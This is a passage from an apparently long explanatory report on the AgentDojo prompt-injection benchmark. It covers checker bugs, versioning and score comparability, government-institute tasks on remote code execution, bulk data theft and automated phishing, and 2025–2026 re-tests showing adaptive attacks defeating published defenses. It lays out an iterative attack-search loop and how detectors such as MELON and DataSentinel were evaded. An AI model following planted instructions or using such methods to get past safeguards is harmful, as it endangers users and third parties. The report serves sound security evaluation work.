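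Suppose a user asks the agent to change a monthly payment to a one-time payment. The agent calls the right tool with "recurring" set to false, but the tool leaves the payment recurring and returns a message saying it has updated the transaction. A check of the bank's records then fails the agent even though it acted correctly, which makes the measured benign utility too low. If an attacker had wanted the same change, the measured attack success rate would be too low.

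The fault had probably changed existing scores little, if at all. Bellibatlu and colleagues traced which verdicts could depend on it. Of the suite's 16 user tasks, one has a checker that reads the faulty field, and their program could not determine whether two others do. Four reference solutions use the tool, but they change only the amount or the recipient. However, an outsider who extended the banking suite with a task that needed the missing feature, such as stopping a standing payment, would encounter the bug and might well blame the model.

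Bellibatlu and colleagues examined all 25 AgentDojo tools that change the environment and found that at least five do not behave as described. One of the five, which invites someone to Slack, never uses the email address it is supposed to send the invitation to. The count depends on how they read each description, and it is a minimum because their method missed most of the faults they planted to test it. On 12 September 2026, they confirmed that a fault in the banking suite was still in the current code and reported it on AgentDojo's tracker as issue 194. None of the outside corrections of the previous two years had fixed it, although people had been using the banking suite throughout.

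### Two sets of version numbers

Correcting a benchmark creates a problem for everyone who has already published a score on it. Suppose a developer reports an attack success rate of 8%, the maintainer then repairs a checker, and an outsider reruns the test and gets 11%. The outsider cannot tell whether the developer made a mistake or the repaired checker counts successful attacks that the old one missed.

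AgentDojo deals with this by numbering the benchmark separately from the software. The package number, such as 0.1.30, covers the whole program, while the benchmark number, such as 1.2, identifies a set of tasks, data and checkers. Because the old and new versions of the benchmark are both available, the outsider can test the developer's report by running the old version to see whether it gives 8% again, then run the new version to see how the correction changes the result.

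Under the rule that Debenedetti and colleagues published with the dataset, new tasks similar to the existing ones raise the benchmark's minor version number, while very different or much harder tasks raise the major version number. The rule does not mention repairs, but the authors also raised the minor version for the first big one, to the travel suite in release 0.1.9. Two releases later, they added missing travel results to the results table in their online documentation.

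The versioning scheme has had gaps. Release 0.1.22 fixed inconsistencies in the benchmark versions, and the notes for several other repairs, including the checker fixes in 0.1.15 and 0.1.21, list no new benchmark version. Testers should therefore record both the release number and the benchmark version. Bellibatlu and colleagues went further and cited the exact state of the code they examined, which identifies it unambiguously.

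Companies withdraw old models, and a withdrawn model's scores cannot be reproduced from the benchmark code alone, even when the version number is known. The stored conversations help because AgentDojo's checkers work from the agent's final answer and the environment before and after the run. Someone could in principle replay the recorded tool calls and apply a corrected checker without the model. That would not work for new tasks, which the old model never saw. When release 0.1.30 changed the message format, the authors made sure the program could still load old logs.

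Scores from different versions are not comparable, because the attack success rate is an average over cases and the set of cases has changed. GPT-4o's 47.7% is 300 successes in 629 cases. With the same model, attack and defense, adding 300 cases would raise the rate to 58% (540/929) if the attack succeeded in 80% of them, or lower it to 36% (330/929) if it succeeded in 10%. Such changes could account for part of the unexplained gap between GPT-4o's attack success rates in the Inspect Evals rerun and on the leaderboard.

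Mixed versions are hard to spot once somebody has collected the scores in one place. Stanford's AIMS Lab publishes a table of item-by-item AgentDojo results, covering 29 combinations of model and defense and 1,081 items. The original benchmark had 726 items, user tasks and security cases combined. Later additions would account for most of the difference. Only 74% of the table's cells contain a result. The page does not explain the gaps, but they would be expected if nobody had run the older models on the newer tasks. The page ranks all 29 combinations by their average, so some of the averages may cover different sets of tasks.

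The AgentDojo paper's introduction and results table also disagree. According to the introduction, current models solve less than 66% of tasks without attacks, and attacks succeed against the best agents less than 25% of the time. In the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves 78% of tasks without attacks, and attacks on GPT-4o succeed 47.7% of the time. Accurate citations of the paper can therefore differ by about a factor of two on attack success. The authors most likely updated the table after new runs and overlooked the introduction.

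### Dependence on one maintainer

The software index's entry for the AgentDojo repository, last updated in about August 2025, lists 75 pull requests from 13 people, of which the maintainers had merged 38. Debenedetti, the lead author, submitted 39 (52%), and his co-author Beurer-Kellner submitted three. The other eleven people submitted 33, with nine and seven coming from the two most active.

The maintainers did not necessarily reject the other 37. Some may still have been open, and others entered the code by another route. The user who found the bugs fixed in release 0.1.21 had submitted seven pull requests and no issues, so items #20 to #26 were probably those seven. If so, the index would count all seven as unmerged, although the lead author had included the fixes in #28. Release notes list only accepted changes, so they don't show refusals either. The available figures therefore show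 that outsiders could get corrections accepted, but not how often they failed.

According to the index, pull requests took an average of five days to close and issues took 18, which looks quick for an academic project. The pull request average includes the lead author's own requests, which he could close whenever he liked, so how long outsiders waited is unknown.

The lead author had a larger role than his share of the pull requests indicates. His account published every release from 0.1.0 to 0.1.34, and the package index lists only one maintainer. One person who knows all the checkers can notice that seven reports belong together and can keep the rules for new tasks consistent. RobustML relied on volunteers to submit evaluations of image defenses, and it suffered because producing them was nobody's job.

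The drawback is that a widely used test depends on one researcher for its upkeep. If he moves on to other work, reports will pile up while developers go on publishing scores from code with known faults. The authors also decide what counts as an error in their own benchmark, and a developer who disagrees has nobody else in the project to appeal to. A correction may lower the scores of defenses that they or their colleagues have proposed. Nothing in the release history suggests that they have misused this position, and they accepted corrections that exposed faults in their own checkers.

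Such a developer could fork AgentDojo. Its licence lets anyone copy and change the code, its documentation describes the dataset as safe to fork, and the index lists 65 forks. The US institute forked it and then sent most of its fixes back, and a revised AgentDojo followed in October 2025. A fork protects users if the maintainer is absent or stubborn. But unless its changes are merged into the original, the two versions' scores are no longer comparable, even though both are called AgentDojo.

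## Tasks and attacks added by government institutes, from January 2025

The best-documented outside contribution to AgentDojo came from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff repaired tasks in the benchmark and added new ones. They also worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against one model. CAISI published the results on 17 January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

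The experiment tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It had one of the best records on AgentDojo for resisting attacks. Anthropic has since replaced it several times, so its scores don't describe a current model. The experiment still matters because it compared ready-made attacks with attacks designed for the target on the same benchmark.

### Three kinds of harm

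Some of AgentDojo's own injection tasks are mild. One in the Workspace suite has the agent email a short greeting to a stranger, and another has it delete a single file. CAISI staff spent several days improving the framework and added injection tasks for three risks they considered more pressing.

The first risk was remote code execution, in which an attacker gets someone else's computer to run a program the attacker has chosen. CAISI gave the agent a command line on a Linux system inside a container, an isolated environment that stood in for the user's computer. The attacker's goal was to make the agent download a program from an untrusted address and run it. In the original suites, a hijacked agent can do only what its tools allow, such as moving money if it is a banking agent. A program running on the user's computer isn't limited to those tools, and the attacker can use it to continue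 with a conventional cyberattack without the agent's help.

The second risk was mass exfiltration, or the theft of data in bulk. One of the new tasks has the agent send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. AgentDojo already had a similar injection task in its Slack suite, in which the agent copies the messages from every channel to a website. But a cloud drive can hold all of a person's work files, and the Workspace agent has access to it even during routine jobs.

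The third was automated phishing. The agent looks up everyone the user has a meeting with and sends each of them a personalized email with a link that supposedly leads to meeting notes but that the attacker could control. The victims include people who never used the agent, and they receive the email from a colleague's real account about a real meeting.

CAISI reports that it frequently got the agent to follow the malicious instructions in all three areas. Developers could therefore learn little about these risks from a good score on the original tasks.

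### From 11% to 81%

The strongest existing attack succeeded against the upgraded Sonnet 11% of the time. Known attacks had hijacked the previous version much more easily, so the upgrade looked like a clear improvement in security on the standard test.

The two institutes then wrote attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and measured success on user tasks they had not used during development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

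The held-out tasks guard against two errors. An attack may work only on the requests that the red teamers used to develop it. It may also have scored well by luck. Suppose the red teamers try 20 attacks on 20 user tasks, and each attack has a long-run success rate of 50%. The best of the 20 will probably succeed on about 14 tasks by chance, so reporting its score would overstate its success rate as 70%. On new tasks, it would be expected to succeed about half of the time.

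Luck could still inflate the held-out score if the institutes used that score to pick the "strongest" attack, and CAISI does not describe how they picked it. But this could not account for a gap of 70 points, which would be about six times its standard error even with only 20 independent held-out cases.

CAISI mentions holding out user tasks but not injection tasks, so the attacks may have been developed for the same malicious goals on which they were scored. All the held-out tasks also came from one simulated office, with the same tools and the same kind of data. To check whether the attacks depended on that setting, CAISI ran them in AgentDojo's other three environments, where they also worked. It concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment they are attacking.

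The experiment shows that 11% on known attacks does not imply a low risk from an attacker who studies the model. It does not show that the upgrade was worthless, because CAISI does not report how the previous Sonnet fared against the new attacks. The older model might have done as badly or worse.

### Five goals and 25 attempts

CAISI also examined what an average attack success rate conceals. It took five injection tasks:

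- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- download and run a malicious script
- send a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
- email the user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and the sent email, and leave the user a ransom demand

The average success rate was 57%, with the harmless email and the ransom demand weighted equally, but rates varied widely between tasks. The malicious script is the most worrying of the five because it had a high success rate and could enable further attacks. Data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason, since one success would do great damage.

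AgentDojo normally runs each security case once, but an attack that fails the first time may work when repeated, and attackers can usually try again. CAISI therefore attempted each attack 25 times. Counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

That increase is surprisingly small. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 is

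1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵

If every task had a 57% chance of success per attempt (*p* = 0.57), the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. The 57% must therefore be an average of very unequal chances. The table gives three invented sets of five tasks, each averaging 57% on a single attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average after 25 attempts |
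|---|---|
| All five tasks at 57% | almost 100% |
| Four tasks at 71%, one at 0% | 80% |
| Three tasks at 93%, two at 2.7% | 80% |

The second and third sets both fit CAISI's averages, but they would present different risks to a company deciding whether to use the agent. In the second set, an attacker can never achieve one of the goals, no matter how many times he tries. In the third, he has an even chance of achieving each of the two difficult goals at least once in 25 attempts, and would probably achieve both with more attempts.

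At least one of the five tasks had a much lower success rate than the 57% average for a single attempt. The average chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts was 80%, so the chance of failing all 25 averaged 20% and must have been 20% or more for at least one task. If *p* is that task's success rate per attempt, then (1 − *p*)²⁵ ≥ 0.2, so *p* is at most 6.2%, or about one attempt in 16.

This calculation assumes that each injection task has one fixed chance of success. If that chance also depends on the user task, some of the variation may be between user tasks, with an attack working almost every time during one and almost never during another. CAISI's results for individual tasks confirm that the injection tasks differ, but they don't rule out differences between user tasks as well.

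Whether to report one attempt or 25 depends on the attacker. CAISI recommends repeated attempts when retrying is easy for the attacker. It is easy for an outsider who sends poisoned emails to a mailbox, unless failed attempts alert someone. Repeating the same attack 25 times is a modest effort, and a real attacker could change the text after each failure, so the success rate could exceed 80%.

### Public tasks and private attacks

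The U.S. AI Safety Institute's fork of the benchmark, AgentDojo-Inspect, is public. The institute first published the fork's entry in the government's data catalogue on 18 February 2025, a month after the blog post. The entry lists Tony Wang, Michael Gerovitch and Benjamin Edelman, all institute staff, as authors.

In that entry, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes four changes, which had different fates:

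| Change in the fork | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A bridge to Inspect, the UK institute's framework for running evaluations | Listed as a feature of the fork |
| Bug fixes in the task suites | Most merged upstream |
| Removal of certain low-quality tasks | Listed as a feature of the fork |
| New Workspace injection tasks on mass exfiltration | Merged upstream |
| A terminal environment with tasks on remote code execution | Listed as a feature of the fork |

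(The institute counts the bug fixes and the removals as one change.)

Merging the exfiltration tasks meant that everyone who used a later version of AgentDojo would test against them. The terminal tasks stayed separate, possibly because they need container software on the tester's machine, unlike the simulated inboxes and bank accounts, and they reached fewer people. A score on the standard AgentDojo suites therefore does not cover remote code execution, arguably the most dangerous of the three new risks.

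The catalogue entry does not identify the low-quality tasks that were removed or explain what was wrong with them, so someone whose scores differ between the fork and the original cannot tell from it how much of the difference comes from the missing tasks.

The tasks are public, but according to a note on the *AgentDojo* page of Inspect Evals, the US and UK institutes' better attacks are not. Outsiders can therefore rerun the test that gave 11%, but not the one that gave 81%.

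There are good reasons to keep the attacks secret. Publishing them would help criminals, and developers could train their models to recognise those particular texts, which would raise the models' scores without making them robust. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the 81% or finding out whether a new defense would have stopped these attacks. Carlini and his co-authors had asked developers of image defenses to release everything an outsider needs to test a claim. This experiment doesn't meet that standard, so readers have to trust two government bodies for its most striking number. The finding is still plausible, because the institutes had no evident reason to exaggerate it and re-tests of image defenses had produced drops of a similar size.

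Meanwhile, developers kept using the old attacks on the new tasks. *SecOPD* (2026) presents a training method against prompt injection and reports results on a version of AgentDojo with the enlarged Workspace suite, but it uses the static attack that comes with the benchmark.

### From 629 cases to 949

The merged tasks also raised the number of security cases. *SecOPD* gives 949 cases for benchmark version 1.2.1, 560 of them in Workspace. Workspace pairs each of its 40 user tasks with every injection task, so 560 cases means 14 injection tasks, up from the original six.

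| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks at release | Cases at release | Injection tasks in 1.2.1 | Cases in 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

The *AgentDojo* page of Inspect Evals confirms that Workspace has 40 user tasks and 14 injection tasks. The eight additions are probably the institute's, because it reports that its Workspace tasks were merged, though not how many. The new total also accounts for the 1,081 items in the Stanford table of AgentDojo results, which is the sum of 949 security cases, 97 user tasks, and 35 injection tasks run on their own.

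The AgentDojo release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms do not announce any new injection tasks. They first mention benchmark version 1.2 in release 0.1.30, in a line about fixing some issues in it. The benchmark had grown by half, and papers still use both totals. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks through an agent's stored memory, gives 629 cases, which is correct for the original release. *SecOPD*, a month later, uses 949.

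The total number of cases also differs in Inspect Evals, which lists only 20 user tasks for Slack. This is probably not a misprint. Inspect Evals reports benign utility of 68.8% for GPT-4o and 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are 66 and 80 tasks out of 96, and no whole number of tasks out of 97 gives either percentage. Its version therefore seems to have one fewer Slack task, which makes 944 cases. By default it also replaces Workspace with "Workspace Plus", which includes the institute's terminal tasks and has 42 user tasks and 15 injection tasks, bringing the total to 1,014.

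Scores depend on which set of cases is used, because all the new cases belong to one suite, Workspace. That suite made up 38% of the cases at release and makes up 59% in version 1.2.1. If a defense stopped every attack in Workspace and half of the attacks elsewhere, the attack success rate would be 30.9% on the old set and 20.5% on the new one.

The added cases may also explain most of the gap in GPT-4o's attack success rate between the leaderboard (47.7%) and the Inspect Evals rerun on version 1.2.1 (31.4%). If the attacks had succeeded in the same 300 cases as before and in none of the 320 new ones, the rate would have been 300/949, or 31.6%. The match could be a coincidence, and checking would require results for each injection task. The new attacks may have failed because stealing data in bulk took more steps than a model from May 2024 could manage. If so, adding harder goals lowered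 the measured attack success rate of an undefended model by about a third without making the model any safer.

By contrast, the attack success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more capable model, rose slightly in the rerun, from 46 successes in 629 cases to about 80 in the larger set. Some of the extra successes probably came from the new tasks. A stronger model can be better at resisting attacks and also better at completing the ones it doesn't resist, and the larger suite has more cases in which the second effect can appear.

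If a defense stops every attack, the enlarged suite provides only slightly stronger evidence that the defense works than the original suite does. The 95% upper bound on the defense's failure rate drops from 0.48% to 0.32% if all cases are independent, and from 10.5% to 8.2% if the outcome depends only on the attacker's goal.

### The institute's later evaluations

CAISI later used hijacking tests to compare US models with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four US models. Agents based on R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and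 stole login credentials.

These harms closely resemble the ones the institute had added to AgentDojo, so the tests may well have been developed from the extended suite. NIST's announcement does not confirm this, since it names neither AgentDojo nor the fork and describes the evaluation's 19 benchmarks only as a mix of public ones and private ones that CAISI built with partners. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which CAISI wrote after helping to analyse a public attack competition, mentions the January 2025 work and the DeepSeek evaluation one after the other but does not connect their test suites.

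The factor of 12 is also hard to interpret because the announcement omits the underlying rates. It could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their downloaded weights instead of through the developers' services, so the results don't reflect any filters in DeepSeek's own service. The announcement also had a political purpose, with the US Commerce Secretary presenting the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but the US government's stake in the result gives CAISI even more reason to publish tests that others can rerun.

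By July 2026, CAISI had its own hijacking benchmark, HijackEval, which it keeps private but describes in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The agent works in a simulated workspace with synthetic emails, calendar entries and documents, into which CAISI inserts attacks. The benchmark has four malicious tasks and three places to plant the attack text, and it checks whether the agent completed the malicious task partly or fully.

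One part of the test uses 31 attacks from public sources. For each combination of model, attacker's task and place, CAISI chooses the best attack on a development set and then measures its success on a separate test set. The experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the same precaution, but it matters more here because, when 31 attacks are compared on a small set of cases, the best score is probably due in part to luck. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

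In the second part, CAISI uses an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and records how the success rate of the best attack so far rises with the number of candidates tried. GLM-5.2 withstood more iterations of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This approach measures how much work an attacker has to do, which a single attack success rate does not. But it covers only one attacker task and one place to plant the attack text, with five independent runs. A failed automated search may also only mean that the search was unsuited to the target, as Tramèr and his co-authors warned about image defenses.

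The comparison with the US models is also uneven. CAISI tested the US models with their developers' additional safeguards on, as the public gets them, and the open-weight models without any, as they would run if a company hosted them itself. This fairly compares what customers would run, but it does not show whether GLM-5.2 itself is easier to hijack than the US models, because some of the difference may come from the safeguards.

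## Published defenses re-tested by other researchers, 2025

The two government institutes had attacked a model, but other researchers in 2025 attacked defenses that academics and companies had published to protect agents. Earlier studies had attacked defenses for image classifiers in much the same way. Most of the agent defenses failed too.

### Eight defenses on two small models

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* as the first study to test agent defenses with adaptive attacks. Two of the four researchers, Qiusi Zhan and Daniel Kang, had built InjecAgent, and the team used 100 of its 1,054 cases. In half of those 100 cases the attack would harm the user directly, and in the other half it would steal data.

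They chose eight defenses:

- Three detectors: a classifier from the company Protect AI, a language model asked whether a tool result contains an attack, and a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable.
- Four changes to what the agent reads: a warning about planted instructions, delimiters around tool results, a repeat of the user's request after each tool result, and a paraphrase of the outside text.
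- One change to the model: further training on attacks that the agent had resisted.

The researchers ran the defenses on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Two of the defenses did not fit the Llama agent's message format, which left 14 combinations of model and defense. For each combination, a program used gradients to optimise the planted text against the agent and its defense. This requires full access to the model's weights and, when the defense is a detector, to the detector as well.

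Without a defense, InjecAgent's original attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Most defenses lowered these rates, and the extra training reduced Vicuna's to 12%. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time in all 14 combinations. Protect AI's classifier caught 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the adaptive ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

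Part of the attacks' success came from tailoring the text to the defense. Zhan and colleagues also tested text optimised without regard to the defense. Against the perplexity filter on Vicuna, this text succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 76% for text optimised to pass the filter. Against paraphrasing on Llama, the figures were 8% and 54%.

The figures of 9% on an undefended Llama agent and over 50% on a defended one come from attacks of very different strength, so the rise does not mean that the defenses made the agent less secure. The attacks controlled only the agent's first step after it read the planted text. On average, they achieved direct harm in about 90% of cases but completed the two-step data thefts in only 68% on Vicuna and 57% on Llama. The study did not measure how the defenses affected ordinary tasks, and it used models far weaker than those in commercial agents.

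### A general attack loop

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025, later at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defenses, some of them on large commercial models. They argue that testing of language-model defenses had become worse than testing of image defenses was a decade earlier. Most developers reused old attack texts, or ran a generic optimiser with little compute and without adapting it to the defense.

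They did not invent a new type of attack. They describe existing ones as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score each one by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method of proposing candidates in light of the results, and repeat.

The loop can use gradients, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for better attempts), a search directed by a language model, or people. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the version they thought most likely to break it. For defenses on agents, they used the language model search and a separate group of human attackers.

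The search gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier attempts and their results, and the model wrote eight new candidates at a time. A second language model rated each attempt from 1 to 10 to distinguish near misses from other failures. The search ran on 80 security cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and workspace suites, with up to 800 queries to the target per case. The researchers left out the banking suite because they considered it less realistic.

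Automatic scoring can also mislead the attacker. In one test outside AgentDojo, the attacking model found how to get a high score in a way that gave no evidence about the defense, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

Four of the twelve defenses were not tested on agents. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from a model. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case tested. DataSentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and flags the incoming text if the model fails to do so. The attack evaded detection every time and made the protected model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

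### Results for the eight agent defenses

Nasr and colleagues say that most of the twelve defenses originally had near-zero attack success rates, but the only original AgentDojo score they quote is 2% for Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions. They reran AgentDojo's standard attack on each defense as a baseline. The table shows results for Meta-SecAlign on its own and for the other defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Benign utility covers all 97 user tasks.

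| Defense | How it works | Standard attack, rerun | Adaptive search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Detector from Meta | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
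| Model Armor | Google's proprietary detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trained model | 5% (2% reported) | 96% | 73% |

(A chart in the paper gives 0% for the standard attack on Model Armor, while the detailed results give 28%. The paper does not explain the difference.)

Five of the defenses let through 15% to 28% of the standard attacks on Gemini. If their developers had reported rates near zero, rerunning the standard attacks on a newer model would have been enough to cast doubt on those figures.

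The jump from the standard attack to the adaptive search also exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the first gets one attempt per case and the second up to 800. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 800 would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

But luck of this kind can't explain the result for Meta-SecAlign. If each attempt had a 0.4% chance of success, half of the successful searches would have needed more than about 160 queries, but the actual median was 37.

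It is fairer to compare the defenses' results under adaptive attack with the 100% attack success rate against undefended Gemini, since the attacker had the same budget in each case. Six of the seven defenses on Gemini lowered attack success from that baseline by at most 11 percentage points. The seventh, PIGuard, lowered it by 29 points, but the agent then solved 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%.

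The defenses made more difference on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Even without a defense, the standard attack never succeeded against this model, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate to 47% with no loss of utility. This result is an exception to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-based defenses add no robustness. The exception may not hold, since they ran only one search per case, found that results varied a lot between runs, and expected a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini too.

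### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user task with an injection task from AgentDojo. Participants saw a pseudonym instead of the model's name and did not know whether a defense was active. They entered text in a web form, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Shorter successful texts earned more points. AgentDojo's checkers were sometimes wrong, so participants could appeal to human judges.

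The human attackers and the search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

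The competition provides little information about how much each defense helped. With MELON, the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the share against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack. The participants who attacked the defended version may have been more skilled, or they may have learned from the undefended one. Each defense was tested on only one pair of tasks.

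Nasr and colleagues report that participants defeated every challenge, yet the participants' success rate against some models, including GPT-5 with Protect AI's detector, rounds to 0.0%. Either each of those models was hijacked, but in fewer than 1 in 2,000 submissions, or a challenge counted as defeated when any one of its models was hijacked.

### Coding assistants as attackers

Both studies needed specialists to design the attacks. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a paper from a workshop on reliable machine learning, tested whether a coding assistant such as Anthropic's Claude Code could design them instead. The assistants read a defense's source code, looked for hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks in ordinary language. They attacked DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT, a rule-based defense that also isolates injected text.

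The abstract reports that the assistants raised attack success rates "by up to 50–60%", without specifying whether these are percentage points. If they are, a rate of 5% could have become 55% or more. If the increase is relative, 5% would have become at most 8%, which would hardly support the paper's conclusion that developers should test against coding assistants before claiming robustness. Percentage points are therefore more likely, but the figure is a maximum and does not show the average increase.

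If the result holds up, re-testing a defense no longer requires a team with years of experience in breaking defenses. Developers could run such tests before publication, and attackers could run them on any defense whose code is public.

### What a re-test needs from the developers

Researchers who re-test a defense need its code, prompts and settings, the exact models used, and a statement of the attacker's assumed abilities. If any of these is missing, they have to make a choice that the developers can later dispute.

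The first study shows how such choices can affect results. Zhan and colleagues trained their own resistant model, so their result for that defense may not apply to other training recipes. They also set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in the original attacks, so the filter could not catch any of them. A lower threshold would have caught some, but it might also have blocked harmless text.

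Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching consist entirely of particular instructions and markers in the prompt, so a re-tester who words them differently is testing a different defense. MELON relies on a prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats this as a sign that the call came from planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and in 95% when the attacker knew the design and the code.

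Testing a defense on a different model can also change the result. *MELON* (2025) reports tests on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The re-test also used Llama, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and Meta-SecAlign. With MELON in place, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded on Gemini but succeeded in 23% of cases on Llama. A developer could fairly object to a re-test that used only a model the defense was never meant for. Open models such as Llama avoid this dispute because anyone can keep running the same version.

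Developers disagree about what counts as the standard attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defense except secret credentials, and it distinguishes attackers who adapt from those who never query the target. *BASIS* (2026) presents a detector that uses a model's internal attention scores. Its standard attacker cannot see inside the model, and its developers treat an attacker who can see the detector's scores as a stronger case to test separately. Either choice works because a re-tester can tell in advance which attacks would refute the claim.

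### The dispute over access and budget

Developers can reply that the re-tests gave attackers advantages a criminal would not have. Zhan and colleagues used the weights of both the agent and the detector, and acknowledge that attacks with less access also need study. Nasr and colleagues' search used the target's responses and, when attacking a detector, its confidence score. Someone who emails malicious instructions to a stranger usually can't see either.

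The search also optimised its text for one user request at a time and counted a case as broken after a single success. A real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask. CAISI's experiment with held-out user tasks suggests that attacks can work on unseen requests, but it covered only one model.

Nasr and colleagues answer that they were testing whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Athalye and colleagues gave a similar answer about image defenses. A defense that a cluster of GPUs can break within a day is not hard to break in the way good encryption is.

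As with image defenses, that standard suits a claim of robustness but does not help a company decide whether the defense is worth adding to others. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and are a useful but limited part of a larger defense. Their results allow a rough check of how much a second layer adds, because they combined the same outside defenses with both Llama 3.3 70B and Meta-SecAlign, a specially trained version of that model.

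| Added defense | Attack success, Llama | Attack success, Meta-SecAlign | Median queries, Llama | Median queries, Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |

(The medians count queries up to the first success and leave out cases that the search never broke.)

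The special training hardly changed how often the attacker eventually succeeded, but it roughly doubled the number of queries needed with PIGuard and increased it sixfold with MELON. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 14 queries would correspond to a chance of about 5% per attempt, and a median of 77 to just under 1%.

This extra work may protect a company if the attacker has to make every attempt against it, because 77 poisoned emails may be noticed. But an attacker who can run the same model and defense can practise in private and send only the email that worked. Public code and downloadable models make this practice easy, although the attacker still has to guess the user's request and the rest of the set-up.

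The attacker's query budget still affects results for newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. A curve of attack success against number of attempts, like the one CAISI records in HijackEval, would settle much of this dispute.

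### How developers responded

The clearest response came in a paper co-written by Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who had helped develop both Meta-SecAlign and StruQ. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) states that the strongest adaptive attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. Its five authors do not claim that the re-test was unfair, though they point out that letting the attacker know the user's request and the surrounding data favours the attacker.

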